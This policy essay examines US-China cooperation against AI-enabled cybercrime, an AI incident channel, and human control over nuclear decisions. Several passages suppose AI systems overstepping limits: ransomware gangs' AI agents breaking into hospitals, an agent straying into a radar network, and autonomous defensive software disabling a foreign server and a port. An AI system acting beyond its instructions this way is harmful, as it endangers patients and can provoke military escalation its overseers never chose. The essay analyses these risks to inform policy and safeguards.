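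American opponents fear that the UN cybercrime convention would help repressive governments more than it would hurt criminals. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025) that Russia and China would use the convention to draw democracies into repression and to weaken security tools that Americans depend on. Human Rights Watch's *Next Steps for Mitigating Harm in the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025) calls the convention "badly flawed" and describes deep divisions over what should count as cybercrime.

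Recent proposals support these critics' arguments better than a hospital ransomware case would. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China has proposed a supplementary protocol that would criminalize intentionally spreading false information using AI. Russia's version includes extremism and "offenses involving historical content", and would let one state's authorities ask for a search in another. A government that agreed to help enforce such rules could end up handing over a journalist's messages.

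AI doesn't require a new list of crimes. As Anjum and Abdalla point out, the convention's wording is neutral about technology, so a gang that locks a hospital's files with an AI agent commits the same offence as one that does it by hand. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before anyone adds offences.

Sierra Leone has pressed for dual criminality, a safeguard that would suit the United States and China well. Under this rule, a country helps with an investigation only if the act is a crime in both countries. That would cover holding patient records for ransom, but generally not spreading "false information" about the Communist Party. The United States and China could adopt the rule between themselves without waiting for 37 more countries to ratify the treaty.

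American and Chinese police already have some practice working together. On 19 November 2026 Xi told Trump that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had brought positive results and could go further, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That is Xi's own assessment, and it includes no arrest figures. Fraud is also an easier subject for cooperation than network attacks, because investigators can trace a payment or a phone number without revealing how a power company defends itself.

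### What each measure would require

Governments could also try to limit criminals' use of AI before the police get involved. Each method requires someone to hand over information or give up some freedom, and most of the information would also be useful to spies.

Threat warnings are the simplest measure. One government tells the other which flaw a gang is exploiting, what the gang's software looks like and which servers it works from. A server's address is fairly safe to share, because the owner of a network can block it without learning much else. Details of an unrepaired flaw are far more dangerous to share, because the other side's spies could use them the same day. A warning can also reveal what the sender can detect. So it would make sense to send addresses at once and hold back the details of a flaw until a repair exists, even though some victims would get less help in the meantime.

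Testing models before release could identify those that would be most useful to attackers. The tests themselves are too sensitive to share, but the two governments could tell each other which kinds of tests they require and what happens if a model proves alarmingly capable of helping attackers. Sharing this information would not prove that a developer had tested honestly, but it would make it harder for developers in either country to argue that testing would put them behind foreign rivals that don't test.

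Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a much less promising subject for cooperation. A gang that stole the weights of a closed model could run it without an account that anybody could shut down. But companies in each country also have to protect their weights from the other country's spies, so neither side will explain its security measures to the other. The most they could reasonably do is warn each other after a criminal theft, and even that would be awkward for the company concerned. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model would count as an "incident", which neither government has said.

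Customer checks would require AI companies to find out who is using their models and to share the details of accounts they close for criminal use. This could stop a gang banned by an American company from signing up with a Chinese one. However, a government could use the system to identify dissidents. Companies could reduce this danger by sharing only the payment details and technical traces of accounts involved in a specific attack, with a court or an independent official checking requests for anything more.

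Under China's proposed protocol, companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services could be liable if they "should have known" that a customer was a criminal. Anjum and Abdalla object that such broad liability would turn companies into an extension of the police. To avoid liability, companies might also refuse any customer who looked unusual. Checks on customers also don't affect someone who has already downloaded a model.

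Rules for releasing open-weight models are aimed at that gap. They need very little secret information, because each government could make its own developers test a model for hacking ability. If the results were worrying, it could make them delay publishing the weights while software companies fixed the flaws the model could find. Both countries would have to do this, because if only one did, a gang would download the other's models.

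Such a rule would also burden China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rely heavily on open weights to win users abroad, while the strongest American models are closed. Beijing could see it as an attempt to hold back its companies. A fairer arrangement would offer China something in return. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected the claims about Mythos were hype. They later began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed.

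In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. Giving Chinese companies access to the strongest American models would be hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to "open it up". Sharing fixes for software flaws would be much easier. If an American model found a flaw in software that hospitals in both countries use, the software's maker could send the fix to all of them, and no one in China would need access to the model. In return, China could delay its most dangerous open-weight releases. Neither government has proposed this exchange, and Kyle Chan of Brookings considers any "grand bargain" on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

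Investigations and arrests require the most detailed information: login records, messages, payment trails and names. Governments also have the most experience limiting what they hand over for these purposes. A request can name one attack and a few accounts, and a judge can refuse it. A government could abuse this process by describing a political opponent as a hacker. Requiring the alleged act to be a crime in both countries (dual criminality) wouldn't prevent this, since both outlaw hacking, so the country receiving the request would also need to see evidence that the attack took place.

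### Accusations from both sides

The two governments would have to cooperate while accusing each other of hacking and theft. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese AI developers had been copying American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The technique, distillation, trains one model on another's answers. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

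That last claim comes close to the wording of 2015, but knowingly supporting something requires more than being aware of it. Distillation also differs from a break-in, because the developers asked the models questions through accounts. The agencies say the developers had no right to use these accounts, which included premium subscriptions shared among whole teams.

China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation is common, including among American companies. In July it had argued that the Chinese models came out around the same time as the American ones, and that some had reached the same standard, according to Xinhua's *La Chine exhorte les Etats-Unis à cesser de menacer de sanctions* (2026). The argument about release dates is fairly weak, because a developer could learn from last year's American model while building a rival to this year's. The argument that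 distillation is common is better, but it doesn't address the complaint about unauthorised accounts.

The dispute complicates joint action against criminals. A company trying to catch a gang that uses false accounts looks for customers who hide their location, share logins or send suspicious numbers of requests. The American agencies accuse Chinese developers of much the same behaviour, so Beijing would have good reason to suspect that a joint system of customer checks was really meant to catch DeepSeek.

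Three days after the American advisory, China's Commerce Ministry accused American agencies of large-scale cyber espionage around the world. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, had said that Chinese companies in fields such as AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets for espionage, a position the ministry called "bandit logic".

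Washington could argue that Ellis's position is consistent with the 2015 promise. The CIA might spy on a Chinese chip company to learn what the Chinese military will soon be able to do, without passing the designs to an American competitor. The company could not check this and would have lost its secrets either way. The ministry also threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law to protect Chinese companies. A Chinese security firm with useful data about a ransomware gang might now hesitate to give it to the FBI, in case its government saw that as helping foreign spies.

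The new American limits on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad have a similar effect. Bessent reasoned, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, that banning the sale of chips made no sense if Chinese companies could rent them outside China. A data centre can apply these limits only if it knows who its customers are, which would also help it spot a gang renting computers to run a stolen or downloaded model. But China's foreign and commerce ministries oppose the limits, and they are unlikely to support customer checks that help catch criminals but also enforce the limits.

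Bessent has also blamed Chinese models for particular attacks. In October 2026 hackers got into internet-connected refrigerator controls at about 700 French supermarkets and the country's public blood bank and set off long defrost cycles, which warmed the refrigerators and spoiled food. Bessent told an audience in Washington on 12 November that the attackers had used a Chinese model and that such models were dangerous because they had no guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. Eight days later he blamed Chinese models for every AI-based attack.

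The reply in the Chinese state press came from an academic rather than a ministry. In *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, said that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence and that investigators should rely on facts instead of politically driven accusations. Hu is right about the missing evidence, but Bessent's claim could still be true.

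Even if Bessent was right about the model, China's government would not be responsible for the attack. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Bessent spoke of "the Iranians using a Chinese model". Because the Guard is a state body, the French case is poor evidence about non-state groups, but it shows how quickly a question about who carried out an attack can turn into an argument about who made the software.

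### An attack on hospitals in both countries

Suppose a ransomware gang in a third country, acting without any government's direction, downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack hospitals in Ohio and Guangdong. The gang's AI agents break in through a flaw in remote-access software, lock patient records and demand payment in cryptocurrency. Hospitals in both countries are turning patients away.

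Once the developer has published the model's weights, several of the measures can no longer help. Security against theft is useless because anyone can download the weights. The developer can't check customers or close accounts, although a data centre might be able to if the gang rents computers to run the model. Testing might have shown in advance that the model could take over a hospital network, but the result would have made a difference only if there had been a rule on release. Even then, a delay would have helped only the hospitals that used the time to patch their systems.

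A warning could still help. Suppose the gang attacks ten hospitals a day in each country for ten days, always from the same servers. If American investigators identify the servers after the first day and Chinese hospitals block them by the end of the second, the warning comes before 80 of the 100 attacks in China. If the warning doesn't reach the hospitals until the end of the seventh day, it comes before only 30. A competent gang would change servers once hospitals began to block them, so the real benefit would be smaller, and a late warning would help even less.

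This warning could stall for ordinary reasons. An official in Washington would have to decide whether a ransomware attack was an AI incident, possibly before anyone knew whether the gang had used AI. Intelligence officers might want to check that the addresses didn't reveal a source. In China, someone would have to believe the message and pass it to hundreds of hospitals. Officials from both countries could remove most of this delay by agreeing beforehand that an attack on hospitals always qualifies, and that the first message contains only addresses to block.

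Sharing information about the flaw itself is harder. If the software's maker has already issued a patch, Washington loses very little by telling Chinese hospitals to install it. If there is no patch, American officials could reasonably fear that Chinese intelligence would use the flaw against American hospitals or government offices that run the same software. Beijing would have the same fear if its investigators found the flaw first. Either government could report the flaw to the maker and ask for a quick patch, which would protect everyone without giving the details to the other government. But this works only if neither country's intelligence service has been keeping the flaw for its own use.

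To find the gang, investigators need login records from the servers in the third country, and the gang can delete them in seconds. The UN convention's rule on preserving data was written for this situation, but it can't help much until the convention is in force and the third country has joined. Until then, the United States and China would have to make separate requests under whatever arrangements each has with that country.

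The United States and China would do better to ask a third country together for help against a gang on its territory. A government that protects a gang because it attacks only Americans, or only Chinese, has much less reason to do so once the gang has angered both powers. This may be the greatest advantage of US-China cooperation in particular, and it requires hardly any exchange of secrets. It would be harder if the third country were an ally of one of them. If Beijing thought Washington would use the case to demand sanctions, it might not want to pressure a friendly government over attacks on hospitals in Ohio, even with hospitals in Guangdong also under attack.

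After an arrest, the governments would have to decide which country tries the suspects. The third country could try them itself using evidence from both the United States and China, so the two would not have to argue over extradition. Each would still have to show how it got its evidence, and might prefer to withhold some to avoid revealing how it monitors networks. Police might find it easier to build the case on the ransom payments, which would reveal less about those methods.

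This cooperation could break down if a senior US official announced, on the first day of an attack on American hospitals, that a Chinese model was responsible. Beijing would have to defend a Chinese company in public, and its police would find it harder to help the FBI in private. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that a model's origin is not evidence of who ordered an attack. Both would benefit, because criminals also use American models.

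### Does sharing expose a country's defences?

Sceptics argue that a country that tells its main rival about an attack also reveals which methods worked. A list of affected hospitals shows which ones were slow to install security updates, and the time between the break-in and the warning shows how long an intruder can go unnoticed. Either China or the United States could collect such details from a dozen criminal cases and use them in a later conflict.

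Some supporters of the talks have made this worry seem more reasonable. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that Washington should keep talking because the talks show where China's AI is going and what it is getting wrong. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that Americans who cut themselves off would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read these remarks too, and if both sides come to the talks mainly to find weaknesses, each will send people who reveal little.

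Much of the information worth sharing about an attack is no longer secret. The gang knows which flaw it used, and its victims know that they were hit. Once the software's maker releases a patch, the flaw is public too. Telling Beijing the address of a criminal's server would do the United States very little harm, and withholding it could lead to another hospital losing its patient records. Investigators can also leave out the victim's name, when they detected the attack and how they found the gang.

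This reply is strong for server addresses, existing software fixes and police evidence about a particular attack. It is much weaker for model tests, and it fails for the security of model weights, where a useful exchange would consist of the details that each side needs to hide. The sceptics are therefore right to oppose a general promise to share everything about AI threats, but their argument doesn't rule out sending a list of addresses to block while a gang is attacking hospitals.

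Either government could also share false information. It could describe its own hackers' server as a gang's, or name a harmless company's server to get the other side to block it. The recipient can check the information before acting, but in the hospital example each day of delay means ten more attacks in each country. A few honest warnings about small cases would give both sides a record to judge by before a large one arose. The 2015 agreement provided for such a record through a twice-yearly review of how well each side answered requests. The published commitments of September 2026 contain no equivalent.

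## Could a cyberattack set off a nuclear crisis, and would an incident channel help?

No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a nuclear crisis, but it is fairly easy to describe how one could. When a ransomware gang breaks into a hospital, investigators can take days to work out who did it. If the same gang broke into a network that carries missile warnings, the network's owner might suspect the start of a war and have only minutes to decide how to react.

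### How an intrusion could become a nuclear crisis

Conventional and nuclear forces often share sensors, communication links and aircraft. Specialists call this entanglement. For example, a satellite that detects nuclear missile launches can also detect conventional ones. An attacker who only wanted to hide conventional launches could therefore also damage the victim's warning of a nuclear attack, and the victim couldn't be sure which effect the attacker intended.

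Spying on such a network also looks a lot like preparing to attack it. Both require getting in and staying hidden, and a saboteur can add the destructive commands later. Defenders who find a hidden program can often see what it has done, but not what its owner meant to do next. They would probably assume espionage in calm times, since both governments spy, but during a crisis over Taiwan they might take the same program for a tool to blind them before an attack. An AI agent that has strayed into the network would be even harder to interpret, because no one may have intended the intrusion.

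Tracing the intruder can easily take days or weeks, while officials may have to react within minutes. Investigators have to follow the trail through rented or hijacked computers, often in several countries, and they may find a machine but not the person who gave the orders.

An intrusion wouldn't necessarily force a president to decide within ten minutes whether to respond with nuclear weapons. The urgent decisions would be smaller, such as whether to move bombers to other airfields, send more submarines to sea or strike back at the intruder's servers. The other government can see some of these steps but may not know what prompted them.

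A third party could therefore cause catalytic escalation without faking a missile launch or controlling any weapons. A terrorist group might do this deliberately, or a criminal gang might do it by accident. Nobody can say how likely this is. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes Melanie Sisson of Brookings as writing that there is "no widely accepted analytical means" of estimating the probability of any type of AI-powered military crisis.

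Some evidence suggests that the two sides would misread each other. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants, which Swaine helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This was only one exercise, but the misreading happened even though the players had time to think and no software was giving them false information.

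In September 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report is reported to have wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials discovered the mistake. This account comes from an analysis in the American magazine The National Interest, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarised. If it is accurate, it suggests that software errors can trigger military preparations before people catch them.

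### An invented crisis, minute by minute

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. The scenario below, including all the times, is invented.

In a hypothetical crisis, Chinese warships have been blockading Taiwan for ten days, and American warships are on their way. Meanwhile, a ransomware gang in a third country is using AI agents to attack any company with a certain flaw in its remote-access software. One such company maintains computers that relay radar data to American commanders, though the gang doesn't know what these computers do.

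- **Minute 0:** An agent locks the files on a relay computer. Commanders lose the data from an early-warning radar in the Pacific.
- **Minute 6:** Technicians find the intruder and trace its traffic to a rented server in Shanghai.
- **Minute 10:** American defensive software automatically floods the server with traffic to disable it. A Chinese port uses the same data centre, and its computers fail too.
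- **Minute 15:** Senior officials hold an emergency call. The satellites have detected no missile launches, but several officials think that China is trying to blind the United States before attacking its ships.

What happens next depends on whether Washington sends Beijing a message.

| Minute | No message | Washington sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Officials debate whether Beijing ordered the intrusion | Washington reports an intrusion, gives the server's address and says that it hasn't decided who is responsible |
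| 22 | The president orders bombers to disperse | A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt; the president keeps the bombers on the ground |
| 35 | Chinese commanders learn that an American attack disabled the port and that bombers are taking off | Chinese technicians disconnect the server, and Beijing denies ordering the intrusion |
| 50 | China moves mobile missiles out of their bases | Washington explains what happened to the port |
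| 60 | American analysts see the missiles moving and advise a higher alert | Neither side has moved its nuclear forces, and investigators start looking for the gang |

The message helps most if it is sent at minute 16, before either side has moved its forces. At minute 35 the sender would also have to explain the failed port and the bombers, and Chinese commanders would have much more reason to think the message was a trick.

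In the middle column, nobody has fired a missile, but a false alarm would now be far more dangerous. The earlier illustration had two equally good, independent sensors. Suppose the crisis has raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand. If a satellite gave an alarm and a working radar detected nothing, the chance of a real attack would be about 9%. If the gang had put the radar out of action, the same alarm would mean a chance of about 91%, even though the gang had not touched the satellite.

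Many things would have to go wrong at once for this scenario to happen. Commanders would probably have other radars and backup links, and the most sensitive networks should be much harder to reach than a supplier's computers. The hopeful column also depends on a Chinese official answering within six minutes, which is a generous assumption.

### What Sisson and Jiang proposed

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote their proposals of September 2026 separately, one from an American and one from a Chinese perspective.

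Sisson proposed that only humans have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, she reasoned that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

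Jiang proposed red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted to protect energy, finance and healthcare, and asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries couldn't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worried about exchanges like the one at minute 10, in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack.

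Sisson's rule might have made a difference at that point in the invented crisis. If the software had needed an officer's approval before disabling a foreign server, the officer could have asked what else was in the data centre. Whether the rule applied would depend on whether the port counted as strategically important and whether flooding a server in self-defence counted as an attack.

The rule would still allow a person to order an intrusion into the other side's nuclear command, though, which is a large gap because such an intrusion could frighten the victim just as much as an autonomous one. A ban on all such intrusions would be safer, but neither government is likely to give up spying on the other's nuclear forces, and neither could check that the other had stopped. None of these red lines would bind a gang. They would only remove one of the explanations officials have to consider for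 an intrusion, and only if those officials believed the other government was keeping its promise.

Of the proposed measures, Jiang's hotline would help most against a non-state intrusion. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The incident channel agreed in September resembles his hotline, but the published commitments don't make it a military line. Bessent's account of the November summit also leaves unclear whether a quiet intrusion into a warning network would be covered, because it might not count as a "major military operation".

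### What earlier hotlines did

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed that slow communication could make escalation more likely, and in June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Written messages have an advantage over phone calls in a crisis because the recipient can translate them properly and consult others before answering. However, the agreement let each leader decide when to send one.

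The agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971 went further. It requires each country to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. The hypothetical intrusion fits the second condition almost exactly, but China is not a party to the agreement.

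The 1971 wording also may not have required the United States to warn Moscow about the false alarm of November 1979. NORAD's own test software caused that alarm, and it was neither an unidentified object nor obviously interference. Brezhnev's letter of complaint referred to press reports. An AI agreement that covered only outside attacks would likewise leave out faults in a country's own systems.

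In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notifications about missile launches and other military matters. *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the centres operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to reassure the Kremlin that the American defensive posture was not aimed at Russia.

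This is the best precedent for an incident channel, because a non-state group had attacked the United States, American forces had gone on alert, and another nuclear power could have misread the alert. It was an easier case than the invented one, since nobody had traced the attack to Russia and there was no crisis between the two governments. The centres also had 13 years of practice by then, so their staff already knew the equipment, the message format and whom to contact.

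ECFR finds that Beijing has "barely any" agreements with Washington on reducing nuclear risks. The two militaries have a crisis line, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected Chinese spy balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the problem to how the Chinese system makes decisions. She says junior officers can't take the initiative with Americans, and nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take "days if not longer". If she is right, a new channel run by a different office would also go unanswered.

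China does sometimes send warnings, though. ECFR reports that China told the United States and other countries in advance about its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although it has rejected calls for new agreements on giving such notice. It could probably do this because its leaders had planned the tests and could approve the message beforehand. The balloon caught them by surprise, as a cyberattack by an errant AI agent or a criminal gang would.

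### What counts as an incident?

In November 2026, Bessent still spoke of the incident channel as something to establish, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The most important choices about it therefore seem open, starting with what should go through it.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that these alerts could include warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world and notice that an autonomous system had done something the other side might mistake for an attack. A warning about rogue AI can usually wait for an expert to check it, but notice of an autonomous system's action may be useless after half an hour.

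The two governments may not mean the same thing by the same words. American and Chinese experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue found this enough of a problem that each team wrote its own glossary, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. Lonergan points out that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the party. Beijing might therefore want to report a chatbot for spreading criticism of the Communist Party, but Washington wouldn't accept that as an incident.

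It would be better to define the most urgent incidents by what they affect rather than by whether AI was involved. In the invented crisis, nobody in Washington knows at minute 15 that the intruder is an AI agent. A rule that covered any unexplained interference with missile warning or nuclear communications, as the 1971 agreement does, would let officials send the message at once.

### Who answers, and how fast?

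In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. In the United States, several agencies share responsibility for it, and in 2026 the treasury secretary did much of the talking. None of these officials would normally be monitoring a radar network overnight.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a coordinating group with subgroups that include technical, industry and cybersecurity representatives, on both the military and civilian sides. They would model it on the two countries' regular talks about military safety at sea, and adapt the existing defence telephone line for military AI. The expertise would be useful, but a committee is too slow for the first hour of a crisis. China could instead set up its own nuclear risk reduction centre, as ECFR suggests, staffed day and night.

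A duty officer would still face the problem Freeman describes. The two governments could avoid part of it by agreeing beforehand on replies that need no approval. An officer could confirm that a message had arrived, ask for a server's address and pass the address to technicians. The leadership could answer "Did you do this?" later. In the first half hour of the invented crisis, confirming receipt and disconnecting the server matter more than Beijing's denial.

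Even an unanswered message could be useful. If Washington moved its bombers and told Beijing it was doing so because of an intrusion, Chinese commanders would at least have another explanation to consider. They might not believe it, but they would be no worse informed than if they had heard nothing.

The line also has to keep working during the attack that officials would use it to explain. An intruder in the communications network could delay or forge messages. The CATALINK project at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, aims to build a crisis communications system resilient enough to prevent a conflict from starting or escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written by three of the institute's staff, also argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Regular test messages would be a simple way to begin, and would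 quickly show whether each side was answering.

### What to disclose, and when to believe a denial

A warning about missile defences is more sensitive than a warning about hospitals. If Washington told Beijing which radar it had lost, it would reveal a blind spot to the country it feared might attack. Its first message should therefore not name the failed sensor. Washington could say that someone had interfered with a warning system, give the address the traffic went to, and ask Beijing to disconnect that address. Beijing might still guess which sensor had failed, but Washington would not have confirmed it.

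A bare denial is very weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would usually deny an attack too. Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that Beijing ordered the intrusion, and that an innocent government would always deny it while a guilty one would do so 90% of the time. A denial would lower their estimate only to about 57%.

Suppose Beijing disconnects the server within half an hour, and that an innocent government would do this seven times out of ten but a guilty one only once in ten. The chance that Beijing is guilty then falls to about 18%. These figures are invented, and the one-in-ten figure assumes the server is valuable to the attacker. If a guilty government had plenty of other servers and would disconnect this one half the time, the chance of guilt would still be about 52%.

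So the channel should be designed to carry information the other side can check, such as notice that a server has gone offline, a copy of its records or a list of the accounts that rented it. Beijing could share this more easily if the intruder really is a criminal gang, because it would be revealing the gang's secrets rather than its own.

### The case for trying, and the risk of deception

Lonergan argues for the channel as a confidence-building measure. She says the United States and China are rivals over AI but both worry about how it might affect nuclear decisions, so sharing information could make accidental escalation less likely. She thinks the Cold War offers some guidance on what to expect, but that US-China relations and the nature of AI bring new difficulties and opportunities.

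Such measures are also politically easier than treaties. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that they are non-binding and don't need the approval of Congress. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports dialogue with other countries on AI as long as it doesn't "drift toward global governance", and a line for exchanging warnings would not involve global governance. But because the measures are non-binding, either government could stop answering without breaking a legal obligation. CNAS (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, supports notifications and information-sharing on military AI but says they are "not a panacea".

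Xiao argues that the two countries first have to get past the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. This is a serious problem for a general exchange about military AI, but less of an obstacle to a message about an intruder neither side sent. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese host of the dialogue with Brookings, suggests starting with misuse by non-state actors and measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents.

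The most serious objection is that a government could use the channel to lie or stall. Jiang wants a hotline to let one side say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A government that had just begun a deliberate attack would say the same. It could move its forces while its rival waited for the results of an investigation, then blame the attack on a faulty AI agent.

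How much this matters depends on what could be lost by waiting. The United States would lose little by delaying a nuclear decision for an hour, since its submarines could still retaliate, but in a war over Taiwan it could lose ships and aircraft in that time. American commanders are therefore right to be wary of a reassuring message when conventional forces are exposed, and no agreement about the channel should require them to do nothing while they wait for an answer. They could switch to backup links, cut off the intruder and move ships out of port, preferably telling Beijing why.

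A record of honest warnings in small incidents would give some protection against lies, but much less at the start of a war. A leader who had decided to invade Taiwan would be unlikely to refrain from lying just to preserve trust in the hotline.

The excuse of a faulty AI agent is easier to deal with. The two governments could agree that whoever reports such an agent must shut it down by a stated time and remains responsible for the damage. A false excuse would then become harder to maintain the longer the attack continued.

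## Can a promise of human control be made precise and checked?

The United States and China both say that people should control nuclear weapons, but they could mean different things by that. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), governments have no shared understanding of "human in the loop", "human on the loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". The exact wording of a promise therefore heavily affects what it rules out.

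### Three wordings and six stages

The table compares three wordings with the six stages of a nuclear decision. The 2022 US promise covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use, and the 2024 Lima sentence covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The third is from Bessent, who said in November 2026, according to The Straits Times, that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved".

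| Stage | 2022 US text | 2024 joint text | 2026 remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Only where "critical" | No | No |
| Assessment | Probably | No | No |
| Advice | Probably | No | No |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a human need only be "involved" |
| Authentication | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Execution | Yes | No | Partly: a human must be involved in the launch |

The 2022 text covers the most, but its scope depends on how "critical" is interpreted. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets. Past practice suggests it does. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase has historically meant that a person checks and analyses what the command systems report, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision. But a government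 that wanted to automate the checking could claim this step wasn't critical.

The 2022 American text is also the only one that covers the decision to stop nuclear strikes. If software kept ordering strikes after the president wanted a ceasefire, that would break the promise in the 2022 text but might not break the one in the Lima sentence.

People sometimes read the Lima sentence too broadly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) cites it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in "the authorization or execution" of a launch, but the sentence doesn't mention execution. China's English version, quoted by Lin, has "human control, instead of AI, over the decision", which is more explicit about AI but also covers only the decision.

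### Hard cases

Suppose an AI system combines the satellite and radar data, reports with high confidence that an attack is under way and recommends a strike. The president approves the strike within two minutes. This complies with the Lima sentence and with Bessent's remark. Lin argues that a human would technically be in the loop even if nobody had checked anything before the recommendation reached the president. An approval without any earlier checks probably would not comply with the 2022 text, since "informing" should require people earlier in the chain.

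A rule could require an officer who has seen the sensor data, and not only the software's summary, to tell the president whether they agree with the summary. This would work better than requiring a minimum time for the decision, because a missile from a nearby submarine might land before that time was up. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. That depends on where the system got its data, since the satellites had detected no launches. An officer who could look at the satellite data directly would have had a good reason to object.

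The pressure to decide in two minutes also comes from missiles in silos, which, as Lin notes, a country would need to launch before an attack destroyed them. Getting rid of those missiles would give a president more time than any rule about software, but it would be a far bigger concession.

A loss of control is harder to notice when software decides which warnings a commander sees. Suppose the software examines 1,000 unusual signals a day and passes on five. The commander can dismiss any of the five but never learns about the other 995. The Lima sentence and Bessent's remark both allow this filtering, and the 2022 text forbids it only if it is "critical".

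Something like this may already be happening. Early-warning sensors use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped interpret "vast data streams". In the quoted testimony, he did not say whether those streams included missile warnings.

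Banning such software would be a mistake. Chris McGuire, who suggested the American promise while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong" because AI will greatly improve early warning. A more practical rule would let software rank signals but not hide them, and require officers to check a random sample of those ranked low. If one in 100 of the low-ranked signals had been wrongly dismissed, a daily sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including a mistake on any given day and a 97% chance over a week. These checks would catch a recurring error, but would probably not catch one missed warning on the day of an attack.

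A president could also approve a response before any attack happens. Under Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal, an AI system would detect the attack and carry out that response. The Lima sentence doesn't clearly exclude such a system, because a defender could say that a human made the decision, only earlier. The argument is weak, since the president would have decided what to do about an attack while the software decided whether there was one. The 2022 text does exclude the system, because no person would take part in carrying out the order. Adding to the Lima sentence that a person must decide after the warning arrives, and that approval in advance doesn't count, would close this gap.

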